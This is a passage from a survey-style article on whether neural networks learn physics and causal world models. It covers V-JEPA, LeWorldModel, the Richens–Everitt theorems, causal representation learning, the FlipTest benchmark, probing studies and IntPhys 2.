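Results on GRASP also conflict. For each property, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of visible frames that gave the best score, and they reported that using a fixed number did little harm. *Time-JEPA* (2026) fixed it at two frames and got 50.7 percent from the original V-JEPA, which is chance level. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises another doubt about the method, because surprise averaged over a whole video may come from parts of the scene unrelated to the violation. Probing studies, which look for physical facts inside a network's representations, have also had modest results. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) separated possible from impossible events only about 58 percent of the time.

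The lead over language models has also narrowed. Villar-Corrales and colleagues devised a test in which a model must match sights to sounds, such as two drum strikes rather than three. Their JEPA network averaged 65.5 percent and Google's Gemini-4 Argon 65.3, while people averaged about 95. The remaining finding is more modest than the one from 2025. Networks do learn some physics from watching, since 70.8 percent is well above chance and nobody programmed the physics in, but they are far from mastering it.

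### LeWorldModel: adding actions

V-JEPA learns only from video and has no input for an action, so we cannot specify a robot's push on a box and have the model predict the result. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a network may have to act on objects to learn how they interact.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, published in March 2026, add the missing input. Their network is tiny, with 15 million parameters, and learns from raw pixels in a few hours on one graphics processor. An encoder turns each frame into 192 numbers, *z*. A predictor takes those numbers and the action, and predicts the numbers for the next frame. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

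loss = | predicted *z* − actual *z* |² + 0.1 × *R*

The second term, *R*, prevents collapse. It projects the representations of many frames onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve. If every frame had the same 192 numbers, the values along each direction would all be identical, and the penalty would be large. *R* replaces the second encoder and the other techniques that earlier versions needed.

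To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It then tries 300 random action sequences inside the model and scores each by how close the final predicted *z* is to the goal's *z*. It keeps the best 30, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats. The robot carries out the best sequence and plans again from what it sees. Planning takes under a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, a rival built on a large image network pretrained by others.

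On Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96 percent of trials, compared with 92 percent for DINO-WM and 78 percent for PLDM, the closest earlier method. When the researchers also trained the network to redraw each frame, its success rate fell to 86 percent, which supports LeCun's view that predicting the picture is a distraction. LeWorldModel did slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube in three dimensions, and worse than both rivals at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. The goals were also fairly easy, since each came from a recorded run, 25 steps after the starting point, and the system never had to reach a situation unlike its training data.

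Maes and colleagues then altered the simulations so that in some runs an object suddenly changed colour, and in others objects jumped to random places. The jumps significantly raised the network's surprise in all three environments they tried, and the colour changes did not. A robot should be more sensitive to the jumps, because colour rarely affects how things move. But teleportation is a very crude violation of physics, and detecting it is little evidence that a network would notice that a box is heavier at one end.

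The main weakness is that these networks plan poorly for distant goals. Each prediction feeds into the next, so errors build up, and Maes and colleagues acknowledge that their planning is limited to short horizons. Larger models and more data have not yet solved this. The world model of Villar-Corrales and colleagues is more than 40 times larger and learned from about 100,000 hours of video before it was given any actions. In simulated houses, it reached 92 percent of goals two seconds away, but only 1.7 percent of goals in other rooms 5 to 10 metres away. When the researchers gave the same planner perfect scores for its candidate plans, it reached 46.5 percent of those more distant goals, so the network's predictions cause much of the failure.

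### Robust agents must have learned the causes

So far the argument has rested on test scores. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind add a theoretical argument that does not depend on any particular network. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its surroundings. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and here it means an intervention on one or more variables.

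The proof relies on an agent's decisions revealing its causal beliefs. Suppose a robot must decide whether to lay a cushion on the floor before it sees the box. Laying the cushion loses 1 point and an uncushioned fall loses 4, so the cushion is worth laying if the chance of a fall is above 1/4. The robot knows that a machine will set the overhang to 9 cm with probability *p*, and otherwise put the box flush with the edge. Flush boxes never fall, and boxes set at 9 cm fall nine times in 20, so the chance of a fall is *p* × 9/20. A perfect robot therefore starts laying the cushion when *p* passes 5/9. An outsider who knows the penalties, and knows that flush boxes never fall, can observe this switch and divide 1/4 by 5/9 to get 9/20, which is P(fall | do(*h* = 9)). Film of the careful packer's table could never supply this number.

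If the robot is allowed to fall short of the best decision by a tenth of the cushion's cost, it may switch anywhere between *p* = 0.50 and *p* = 0.61, so the outsider's estimate lies between 41 and 50 percent. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that perfect decisions under all such mixtures of interventions determine the causal model of everything that affects the agent's payoff, including variables the agent never sees. Nearly perfect decisions determine an approximation, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an agent with the causal model can work out good decisions.

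The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not alter the variables that determine its payoff. A cushion meets this condition because it does not affect whether the box falls, but a push does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up that does so.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the surroundings. If the cushion were free, the robot would always lay it and reveal nothing.
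- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and do so without retraining. It may know which intervention has taken place.
- The result covers almost all decision tasks, with exceptions only where the numbers happen to cancel out.

Defenders of the hybrid can also use this result. It confirms that shortcuts such as the colour of the tape are not enough, because a robot without causal knowledge will fail under some shift in conditions. Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, as in the example of the two storerooms.

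Defenders of the single network argue that the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its causal model. It holds for any architecture and any training method, so the knowledge may sit anywhere in the network's weights, and nobody needs to have written an equation or be able to read what the network learned. Richens and Everitt argue that one can always extract a causal model from a sufficiently robust agent, and they did so for simulated agents in worlds with two hidden yes-or-no variables. But their method requires the agent's decisions under a great many interventions on variables that the experimenter has already named, which would be an enormous experiment for a warehouse robot.

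The theorem also describes only what would have to be true of a robust network, and doesn't show that any existing network is robust. In one comparison, *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) trained world models with and without a written causal graph on matched data. When the models could observe everything, the graph made no difference to their errors in unfamiliar conditions. It helped when part of the scene was hidden or the layout changed. A sealed box is an example of a partly hidden scene.

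### New goals and new surroundings

A year later Richens, Everitt and two colleagues asked what an agent must know to pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, measure the difficulty of a goal by its depth, *n*, the number of steps the agent must achieve in order. They assume that the agent's chance of success is never more than a fraction *δ* below the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

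√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Suppose an action works 45 percent of the time and an agent falls at most a tenth short of the best possible performance. If the agent can handle goals of depth 10, the error in its model of the action's success rate is at most about 25 percentage points. At depth 100, the limit is about 7 points. An agent that can carry out long plans reliably must therefore have an accurate model of what its actions do, whether or not its designers gave it one. The proof again uses the agent's choices between two goals to infer which one it is more likely to achieve.

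Richens and colleagues prove that agents that care only about the immediate result are an exception, because their choices need not contain any information about these probabilities. They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. In a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

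This model contains less causal information than the 2024 theorem requires. If blue tape always goes with evenly filled boxes, a robot can reach any goal in that storeroom without learning whether the tape, the filling or the packer explains the pattern. It needs that information only if somebody changes the tape. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new surroundings takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. A network's ability to follow a wide range of instructions therefore doesn't show that it will be safe in a different building.

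The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its world, but a robot cannot see inside a sealed box. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose their actions partly at random.

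## The case for learning the causal variables from data

Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a robust network has learned a causal model, but the model may be spread through the network's weights where no engineer can find it. Some researchers want the model kept in a known place, as a short list of variables with links between them. They want the system to learn this list from data, whereas the builders of hybrids want people to write it. A robot built this way might discover that boxes have an offset *d*, and an engineer could then look up *d* and check it.

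*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) credits Schölkopf and colleagues with naming this research causal representation learning in their 2021 paper, which is its founding statement. Older methods for finding causes start from a table whose columns are already sensible variables, such as altitude and temperature. A camera supplies only pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues write the picture as

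*X* = *G*(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ)

where the *S*'s are the causal variables and *G* is whatever turns them into an image *X*. The network has to work back from *X* to the *S*'s, and find the links between them, without ever seeing *G*.

### What makes a variable the right one

Schölkopf and colleagues start from the assumption of independent causal mechanisms, which means that the processes in a system do not influence or carry information about one another. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both countries. If a model first describes the altitudes and then how temperature depends on altitude, only the first part has to change to apply it to the other country. Both parts would have to change if the model described the temperatures first and then worked back to altitude.

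From this they derive the hypothesis that changes are sparse, meaning that a small change in the world usually alters only a few mechanisms. If a finger holding up a cube moves away and the cube falls, many pixels change, but the only positions that change are those of the finger and the cube. Training can therefore favor variables in which most changes look small.

Objects are natural candidates for some of these variables, because one can usually move an object without moving the rest of the scene. A common way to find them without labels is slot attention. The network has a fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers, and the slots compete over several rounds for the features of the image. In a video, each frame's slots start from those of the previous frame, so a slot tends to stay with the same object. But a slot for the cardboard box may hold 128 unnamed numbers, and the method doesn't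 ensure that the overhang and the colour of the tape are represented by separate numbers.

### Two descriptions of one film

Suppose a film shows someone repeatedly setting down two cups on a table. The left cup lands at position *x* and the right cup at *y*. The two positions vary independently, each following a bell curve of the same width around its own average. One network describes every frame by *x* and *y*. Another uses the midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2, and the gap, *y* − *x*. Both networks can redraw every frame perfectly, and in both the two numbers vary independently, because the midpoint gives no information about the gap when the bell curves have equal width. More film would therefore not help to choose between the two networks.

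Now a robot pushes the left cup 2 cm to the right, and each network represents the push as a change to one of its variables. The first network raises *x* by 2 and correctly predicts that the right cup will stay where it was. The second may raise the midpoint, keep the gap fixed, and wrongly predict that the right cup will also move 2 cm to the right. Or it may shrink the gap, keep the midpoint fixed, and wrongly predict that the right cup will move 2 cm to the left.

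Learning causal variables from data raises the problem of identifiability. Variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one set of variables, apart from harmless differences such as names and units. Schölkopf and colleagues note that observations from a single fixed source allow infinitely many sets.

A film of the push would be enough to choose between the two networks. The right cup stays still, so only one of the first network's numbers changes, while both of the second's do. The first network therefore fits the sparse-change hypothesis better. But if the robot only ever moved a tray with both cups on it, the gap would never change, and the second network, which represents the midpoint and the gap, would fit better. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the variables a network can separate depend on which interventions appear in its data. Other information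 can also help, such as data from several surroundings, the order of events in time, or a second sensor that responds to only some of the causes.

### A light tunnel with known causes

Most proofs of identifiability assume unlimited data and perfect training. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three published methods on a real apparatus, a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and some light sensors. Five settings determine what the camera records: the brightness of red, green and blue, and the angles of the two filters. The researchers chose the settings, so they knew the correct values. An ordinary network trained on those values could read all five from the pictures, so the pictures contained the information needed to recover them.

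They gave each method the kind of extra information it calls for:

- The contrastive method received 60,000 pictures, including sets in which the researchers had shifted one setting at a time. On a score where 1 is perfect recovery, it reached 0.89 on noise-free simulated pictures of the tunnel but only 0.29 on real ones. Five training runs on the real pictures produced five very different graphs.
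- The multiview method compared the camera with the other sensors. It recovered the lamp's colours but not the filter angles, even though two of the sensors measured those angles almost directly.
- CITRIS, which learns from sequences, was told at every step which setting had changed. Its variables explained about 9 percent of the variation in the matching settings on real data and 12 percent on simulated data.

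The tunnel is far simpler than a kitchen or a warehouse, and two of the three methods did no better when the researchers removed the real-world noise. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that other network designs or more data would have helped. They also point out that they made up the causal links among the settings, so they tested whether a method can recover the variables from pictures, not whether real causes are arranged as the theories assume.

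Newer methods do better in their own tests. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports a recovery score of about 0.95 on synthetic data, where two earlier methods scored 0.47 and 0.76. On real data, the paper tests only forecasting, which can improve even if none of the variables are right. Chen, Deng and colleagues make the same objection to much of the field in *CausalVerse* (2025). They built 24 realistic simulated scenes with known causes, including collisions, robots and traffic, and found existing methods hard to apply where the images were complex.

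Even a high recovery score should be interpreted with care. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that each of the usual scores depends on its own assumptions, for instance about how the true variables are distributed, and is misleading in predictable ways when those assumptions don't hold.

### A causal graph inside a world model

Several systems from 2026 build causal structure into a network that predicts what happens next. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* adds a layer between the part of the network that encodes the image and the part that predicts the next state. The layer sorts the encoded numbers into factors and learns a table *A* of the strength of each link between factors.

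The links must not form a loop, since a factor can't be its own cause. Training works by small adjustments and cannot simply forbid loops, so the researchers add a penalty:

penalty = tr(exp(*A* ∘ *A*)) − *n*

Here *n* is the number of factors, and *A* ∘ *A* is the table with every entry squared, so that negative links can't cancel positive ones. The exponential of a table adds up all the chains of links, with longer chains counting for less. The trace, tr, keeps only the chains that end where they began. With two factors and a link of strength 1 from the first to the second, the penalty is zero. Adding a link of strength 1 from the second to the first raises the penalty to about 1.09, and training pushes one of the two links towards zero.

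The researchers first train the world model as usual, then freeze it and train the causal layer, and finally freeze the layer and retrain the predictor. They tested eight kinds of network in four simulated settings: three bodies moving under gravity, flat shapes being pushed around, cubes being pushed around, and a chemistry task. After each intervention in the simulator, the network had to rank the true next state first among a set of candidates.

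On the gravity task, the layer raised the average success rate from about 12 to 24 percent, and in the best case from 11 to 41 percent. Of the 32 combinations of network and task, it helped in 21, made no difference in one and hurt in 10. The largest drop was on the chemistry task, from 53 to 36 percent.

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers removed one part at a time from a version for the gravity task:

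| Version | Ordinary prediction | Prediction after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88% | 11.5% |
| New training, no causal layer | 80% | 27.7% |
| Causal layer, no labels from the simulator | 9% | 26.7% |
| Everything | 91% | 31.0% |

Removing the causal layer loses only about 3 of the 19.5 points of improvement after interventions. The rest seems to come from the way the network was trained. The labels in the third row are the simulator's true positions and velocities. They specify what the network's factors should be during training, so the system largely avoids the identifiability problem. The researchers prove that their method identifies the graph, but the proof assumes that these labels determine every factor.

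The evidence that the graph is right is a picture in which the learned links resemble those derived from the equations of gravity, with no score for the match. The match can't be complete, because each body pulls on the others and the penalty removes loops. The true pattern contains loops unless the graph indexes every variable by time.

### Hiding an object and moving one

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses object slots and no explicit graph. It extends JEPA, which predicts a representation instead of a picture. Training hides the recent history of some objects, leaving only the first frame to identify them, and the network has to fill in the missing histories from the visible objects. For example, if a resting ball suddenly rolls away, a hidden ball probably hit it. The network can't infer this if it treats every object separately, so training pushes it to learn how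 objects affect one another.

The researchers tested this on CLEVRER, a set of questions about computer-generated videos of colliding objects. Hiding four of the seven slots raised the share of what-if questions answered correctly from 47.7 to 68.8 percent. With a different slot encoder, hiding two slots raised the share from 41.1 to 60.2 percent, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1 percent. On Push-T, the simulated block-pushing task, the system succeeded in 88.7 percent of trials, compared with 76.0 percent when no slots were hidden and 91.3 percent for DINO-WM. It planned more than eight times faster than DINO-WM because it described each frame with about 1 percent as many numbers.

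These gains are useful, but they are not evidence that the network found the causes. Inferring that a hidden ball must have hit the visible one means reasoning from effect to cause, and training rewards any clue that helps. If blue tape always goes with evenly filled boxes, the tape is an excellent clue to a hidden box. Nam and colleagues say that they do not claim to identify causes and have not compared what the network learned with a known causal graph.

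Hiding an object changes only what the network sees, so Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, add the missing comparison by changing the simulated world. They save the full state of a simulator and run it twice from that state, once with an action and once without, keeping everything else identical, including the random numbers. Any difference between the two runs is the effect of the action, and they train the network to predict it.

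One test used a made-up system of four objects in a ring, each affecting the next, plus three irrelevant variables that were correlated with the action during training. One network had to choose a single variable for the action to affect directly, as the sparse-change idea suggests. It chose an irrelevant one in every test case. When the researchers also trained it on which variable responded first in the paired runs, it found the right object in 99.95 percent of cases. The sparsity constraint had set the number of variables, but the network needed the interventions to identify the right one. A similar signal about response order recovered all four links of the ring.

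The networks' prediction errors did not show this. The network with the lowest error had no representation of where an action enters. Most of the evidence for learned causal variables consists of better predictions, so this result weakens it.

The recovery also depends on a fast enough camera. If *A* affects *B* and *B* affects *C* between two frames, the data look the same as if *A* had affected both directly. On a larger ring, the score for recovering direct links dropped from nearly 1 to 0.55 when two steps of the chain occurred between frames, and to 0.34 when four did.

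The benefits shrink when the model learns from pixels instead of ready-made variables. In CausalWorld, a simulator in which a robot finger pushes a block, training on pairs cut the error in predicted effects by about 20 percent when the block's mass and friction changed. It also raised the error of ordinary predictions by about half. Using the pairs on an already trained network avoided that increase and still cut the error in effects by about 13 percent. But when Resani and Shi added the method to a LeWorldModel planner, its success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. They don't claim to have identified the underlying mechanisms, and their pairs require returning to exactly the same state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real table.

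### How often a better plan does harm

A single fixed graph suits robots badly, because a robot's own actions decide which objects touch. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, propose a model that draws a new graph for every action it considers:

1. From what has happened so far, the model infers one hidden physical situation, made up of masses, friction and random disturbances.
2. For each candidate action, it works out which objects will push on which, and how strongly. If the gripper pushes a red block into a blue one, there are links from gripper to red and from red to blue. If it lifts the red block instead, the second link may disappear.
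3. It runs the same hidden situation through each graph and compares the futures.

This is Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals, with a learned model in place of the equations. Comparing two plans in the same situation takes less computation, because a heavy block is heavy under both plans and errors that affect both alike cancel out. If the plans' results have a correlation of 0.9 across situations, ranking them equally reliably takes only a tenth as many simulated runs as it would if each plan were simulated in separate situations.

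Sharing the situation also lets the model estimate how switching actions would change the outcome in a particular case, which ordinary logs can't determine. Suppose a robot has two programs for placing boxes with a 9 cm overhang, and its logs show that each drops 9 boxes in 20. Switching from program A to program B makes no difference on average. But B might set boxes down the same way round as A, or it might turn them round first, and the logs would show the same drop rate in either case.

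If B sets the boxes down the same way round, both programs drop the boxes with *d* above 1, so switching never causes a fall. If B turns them round, the offset changes sign, and B drops the boxes with *d* below −1. Out of every 20 boxes, switching then saves 9 and drops 9 that A would have left standing. The probability of harm is either zero or 45 percent, and we can't determine which from more logs of the same kind, because each box goes through only one program.

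Yang and colleagues prove the general result with two models. Each action's outcome follows the same bell curve in both models, but the two actions' outcomes are always equal in one model and always opposite in the other. Logs can determine the average effect of switching actions, but even that requires them to record everything that influenced the choice of action. The careful packer's logs don't meet this condition because they omit the weight the packer felt before placing each box.

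WhatIf fills the gap with an assumption about how actions and hidden situations combine. Yang and colleagues add a training check. The model predicts the result of a different action, infers the hidden situation from that predicted result, and must then reproduce what actually happened. This catches a model that loses information about the hidden situation along the way. But both models in their own proof would pass, because the hidden situation can be inferred from an opposite outcome as easily as from an equal one. To get the right answer, the system needs either paired runs from a simulator, which Yang and colleagues include as an option, or real trials of both programs on the same box, provided the first fall doesn't shift the contents.

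The planner then considers only the plans whose probability of harm is below a set limit, and picks the one with the best average result after a deduction for uncertainty. Harm means doing worse than the current plan, so the current plan always passes. Suppose that, out of every 100 boxes, a new plan would save 40 that the current plan drops, but drop 5 that the current plan doesn't. With a limit of 1 percent, the robot would keep the current plan, because the new one has a 5 percent probability of harm.

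Yang and colleagues describe how they would test this but report no results. They intend to use CausalWorld and a set of simulated robot tasks, copy the simulator's state, and run the alternative actions with the same random numbers. They would then count how often switching plans actually made the outcome worse and compare that rate with the limit the planner was supposed to respect.

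## Can networks read the facts that decide what happens next?

Every approach described so far has to extract a few decisive quantities from the camera image, such as the overhang that determines whether an evenly filled box falls. Networks that generate video often get such outcomes wrong. The network may never compute the overhang from the image, or it may represent the overhang internally without that affecting the video it generates. In the first case, the system needs another way to measure the scene, while better training might be enough in the second.

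### Two pictures with opposite futures

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) introduces FlipTest, a test set built around this sort of decision. It has 1,680 starting pictures from 25 tasks, 10 of them simulated and 15 based on real scenes. One simulated task shows a 20 cm cube at the edge of a desk. In one pair of pictures, the cube's centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge in the first and 2.9 cm past it in the second. The camera and colours stay the same, so only the overhang determines whether the cube falls. In other pairs, the outcome depends on whether a ball is slightly wider than a pipe, or which of two cubes sits further out on a seesaw.

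The main test uses 300 pairs and works as follows:

1. A video world model receives one picture and a sentence naming the possible outcomes, and generates a video of what happens next.
2. Two VLMs watch the video without seeing the correct answer, and each reports which outcome it shows.
3. The video counts as correct only if both VLMs report the true outcome. An unclear video counts as wrong.
4. The model solves a pair only if both of its videos are correct. Guessing would solve 25 percent of pairs, and always drawing the same outcome would solve none.

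Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, the best of 11 video world models, solved 18.3 percent of the pairs when real and simulated scenes were weighted equally. It solved 31.3 percent of the real-scene pairs. No model solved more than 5.3 percent of the simulated pairs, and none solved any pair with the box. Size and specialised training helped little. Three models from the Cosmos family, built for robots and other physical machines, scored between 10.3 and 13.7 percent.

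A model can score below 25 percent without preferring the wrong answer, because drawing the same outcome for both pictures always fails, and the models mostly do that. Of the 150 real-scene pairs, Gemini Omni Flash drew the same outcome in 86, solved 47, and swapped the two outcomes in only 4. A model that guessed would swap the outcomes about as often as it got them right, so this network does extract something relevant from real scenes, perhaps from familiar cues such as a cup hanging far over an edge. There is little sign of this on the simulated pairs, where it solved 8 and swapped the outcomes in 4.

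In a second test, the researchers moved the object in three equal steps, and only the middle step changed the true outcome. For example, a 20 cm box might hang over the edge by 7.6, 9.2, 10.8 and 12.4 cm. The video models changed their predictions about as often on the other two steps as on the middle one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a VLM that answered in words, changed its answer on 61 percent of the middle steps and 15 percent of the others.

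A third test used 30 positions in each scene, most of them close to the tipping point. For three video models, the share of videos in which the object fell, slid or tipped was nearly the same on both sides of the tipping point. For two VLMs, the corresponding share differed by about 60 percentage points.

### Measuring the picture

To find out which part of the task fails, Luo and colleagues tested another VLM, Gemini 4 Argon, on the pictures in three ways. In the first, it answered directly. In the second, it worked as a coding agent, writing programs to measure the picture before answering. In the third, the agent also rebuilt the measured scene in a physics engine and reported what the simulated objects did.

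| Method | Real-scene pairs solved | Correct answers on the 30-position test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Best video world model | 31.3% | Not compared; no clear change at the boundary |
| VLM, answering directly | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| Coding agent, measuring | 93.3% | Over 99% |
| Coding agent, measuring and simulating | Over 91% | Over 98% |

The VLM in the third row is an end-to-end network, so the pictures contain the deciding facts and a network can read many of them. But its readings are rough. It was correct only 38 percent of the time at positions right next to the boundary, and its accuracy didn't pass 90 percent until eleven steps away. Within a task, its errors were mostly in the same direction. For example, it classified blocks resting on a slope as sliding.

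Measuring with code removed nearly all of these errors. On real objects at a table edge, it raised the share of solved pairs from 70 to 100 percent. It helped least where the quantity that decides the outcome is three-dimensional and hard to see from a single view. The measuring agent solved only 60 percent of the pairs in which a hand pulls away the book propping up a stack. It was also slow, taking about ten minutes per picture.

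Other tests support the view that VLMs are better at judging roughly what will happen than at estimating quantities. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 VLMs and found that they did reasonably well on commonsense questions but struggled with Newtonian quantities. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 3,300 questions with numerical answers and found that the models relied more on knowledge from training than on the video. A VLM that relies on how far cups usually overhang will do well only when the overhang is typical.

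These results are encouraging for the hybrid because writing down the scene state helps a great deal, but the physics engine added almost nothing. The agent recorded a verdict from its measurements before building each simulation, and the simulation changed that verdict in only 4 of 761 cases, correcting three errors and introducing one.

Luo and colleagues call explicit simulation redundant, which is fair for these tasks because each has a sharp threshold. Once the agent has measured the overhang, it needs only the rule that a box falls when its centre of mass passes the edge, and the language model had already learned such rules. One inequality was therefore enough to replace a causal model, as it was for the box with the hidden weight. Simulation should matter more when a robot has to compare many different pushes, or when several objects affect one another over time. FlipTest gives only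 a little evidence on this, from tasks such as dominoes and colliding balls.

### Choosing the future and drawing it

A video model has to predict what happens and draw it, and it could fail at either. The researchers therefore repeated the main test with the true outcome written into the instructions. Gemini Omni Flash's score rose from 18.3 to 73.7 percent, with 86.7 percent on real scenes and 60.7 percent on simulated ones. Every other model improved too.

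So most of the failures come from predicting the wrong outcome, though some come from errors in drawing it. The test doesn't show whether the network failed to represent the overhang or represented it but didn't use it, because either fault would make the box fall in both videos, and an instruction stating the outcome would fix either one.

The scores make the comparison with measuring look cleaner than it is. For the simulated box, the instructions mentioned that the outcome depends on how far the box overhangs, so the agent didn't have to discover which quantity mattered. On the slope, a block slides once the angle passes 26.6 degrees because its friction coefficient is 0.5, and a still picture can't show that coefficient. The measuring agent still got every slope picture right in the 30-position test, so either its instructions supplied the coefficient or it assumed a common value. The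 simulated boxes are also evenly filled, so the test leaves out hidden weights.

In the real-scene half of the test, only 59 of the 300 pictures come from filmed events with known outcomes. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic stills, whose outcomes follow from how the researchers made them. Almost all the tasks have two possible outcomes, most involve rigid objects, and each video model gets only one attempt per picture. All 11 models generate pictures, so the results are not evidence about JEPA networks.

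The use of VLMs as judges is a smaller worry. In a sample of 600 videos, one judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, agreed with a person 79 percent of the time. The test that stated the outcome used only the other judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which counted 86.7 percent of Gemini Omni Flash's real-scene pairs as correct. Without the stated outcome, that judge alone counted 34.7 percent as correct. Judging errors may lower the video models' scores, but they can't account for most of the gap between 31.3 and 93.3 percent.

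### What probes find inside video models

Probes provide evidence that networks contain more information about physics than their videos show. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the values inside a finished network, without changing the network. If the probe can tell possible events from impossible ones, the information must be in those values.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026), Esmati, Nath and colleagues probed three diffusion models, which make a video by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A real video isn't made this way, so the researchers ran the steps backwards, from the video to noise, and recorded the network's internal values along the way. They then trained a simple probe on each layer.

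Probes on the best model, WAN-1.3B, classified single videos correctly 81.3 percent of the time on average across two test sets, IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes on V-JEPA 2 reached 71.4 percent. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input reached only 50 percent, which is chance, so the network's processing had made the information readable. Other probes recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost exactly and explained 88 to 99 percent of the variation in its starting speed.

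A larger model from the same family, Wan2.2, solved only 14 percent of FlipTest pairs. This fits the idea that video models encode physical facts but don't use them properly, though the two studies used different models and different scenes. Locating a visible ball's starting position is also easier than telling which side of the desk edge a centre of mass is on.

A probe trained on IntPhys could also learn the rendering shortcut that Villar-Corrales and colleagues removed from their version, which makes the 81.3 percent an unreliable measure of how much physics the network encodes. The shortcut would not explain the results on InfLevel or with the thrown ball.

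Esmati and colleagues also looked for the layers that affect the finished video. They added random noise to one layer at a time, generated a new video, and used a probe to score how plausible it was. Noise in the early layers generally did much of the damage, while physical information was easiest to read in the middle layers. They suggest that physical information enters in the early layers and becomes readable later. But noise in the early layers can damage many aspects of the video at once, and the plausibility score comes from the same kind of probe that the experiment is meant to check. They describe their results as correlational.

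### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to IntPhys. It has 1,416 videos in realistic simulated settings, many with a moving camera, and tests four principles: hidden objects still exist, objects keep their shape, they move without jumps, and they don't pass through one another.

Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path, and in two of the videos a brick blocks the path. With the brick there, the ball should bounce off and can't pass straight through. Without the brick, it should roll straight on and can't change course. A model therefore has to connect the ball's motion with the brick, because it can't succeed by preferring one kind of motion.

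The original V-JEPA scored 53.8 percent here, down from 98 percent on IntPhys. V-JEPA 2 did best in 2025, with 57.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.6 percent. People got 96.4 percent right. Whether there has been progress since then depends heavily on what counts as a result. In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues reported that their world models stayed close to chance, even with larger networks and longer training. The probes of Esmati and colleagues scored between about 55 and 68 percent.

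In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues extracted more information from existing networks by using a stronger probe. Their probe can compare different moments in a video, whereas a simple probe receives only an average over the whole clip. They trained it on 151 IntPhys 2 scenes and tested it on 51 others. A scene counted as correct only if the probe ranked both possible videos above both impossible ones. Random ranking would achieve this about 17 percent of the time. The best result was 73.9 percent, from VideoMAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of a video.

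Punzo and colleagues also used pairs of similar videos from Minimal Video Pairs. With V-JEPA, a simple probe got both videos right in 47.5 percent of pairs and the stronger probe in 95 percent. The information is clearly in the network, but a probe this powerful may do part of the physical reasoning itself. They claim only that a probe can recover the information, not that the networks use it.

The two studies differ on which networks encode the most information about physics. Diffusion models did best in the first study's main comparison. In the second, the diffusion model LTX-Video did worst with the stronger probe on both test sets. The type of probe and the choice of videos affect the ranking, so neither study shows that one way of training is best.

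The highest score comes from a method that hardly involves physics. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) used four networks that process still images and were not trained on video. Each network turns every frame into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point, so a video becomes a path through those points. In each pair of videos, the method labels as impossible the one with the more irregular path, judged by sudden changes in speed or direction. Each network alone was right 59 to 62 percent of the time. A majority vote was right 77.5 percent of the time, and using the most confident network's answer for each pair raised this to 93.3 percent.

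That is a surprisingly large gain. Four independent judges who were each right 60 percent of the time would reach about 65 percent by majority vote, with ties split evenly. At least one of them would be right on about 97 percent of pairs. To reach 93.3 percent, the method must pick a correct network on nearly every pair that has one. The result also comes from the main set, whose answers are public. A separate set of 344 videos would be a better test because its answers are private, according to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*.

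| What was tested on IntPhys 2 | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked in words (2025) | 55.6% | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2, by its surprise (2025) | 57.5% | 50% |
| Simple probes, Esmati and colleagues (2026) | about 55–68% | 50% |
| Strongest probe, Punzo and colleagues (2026) | 73.9% | 17% |
| Single image networks, Internò and colleagues (2026) | 59–62% | 50% |
| Most confident of four image networks (2026) | 93.3% | 50% |
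| People | 96.4% | 50% |

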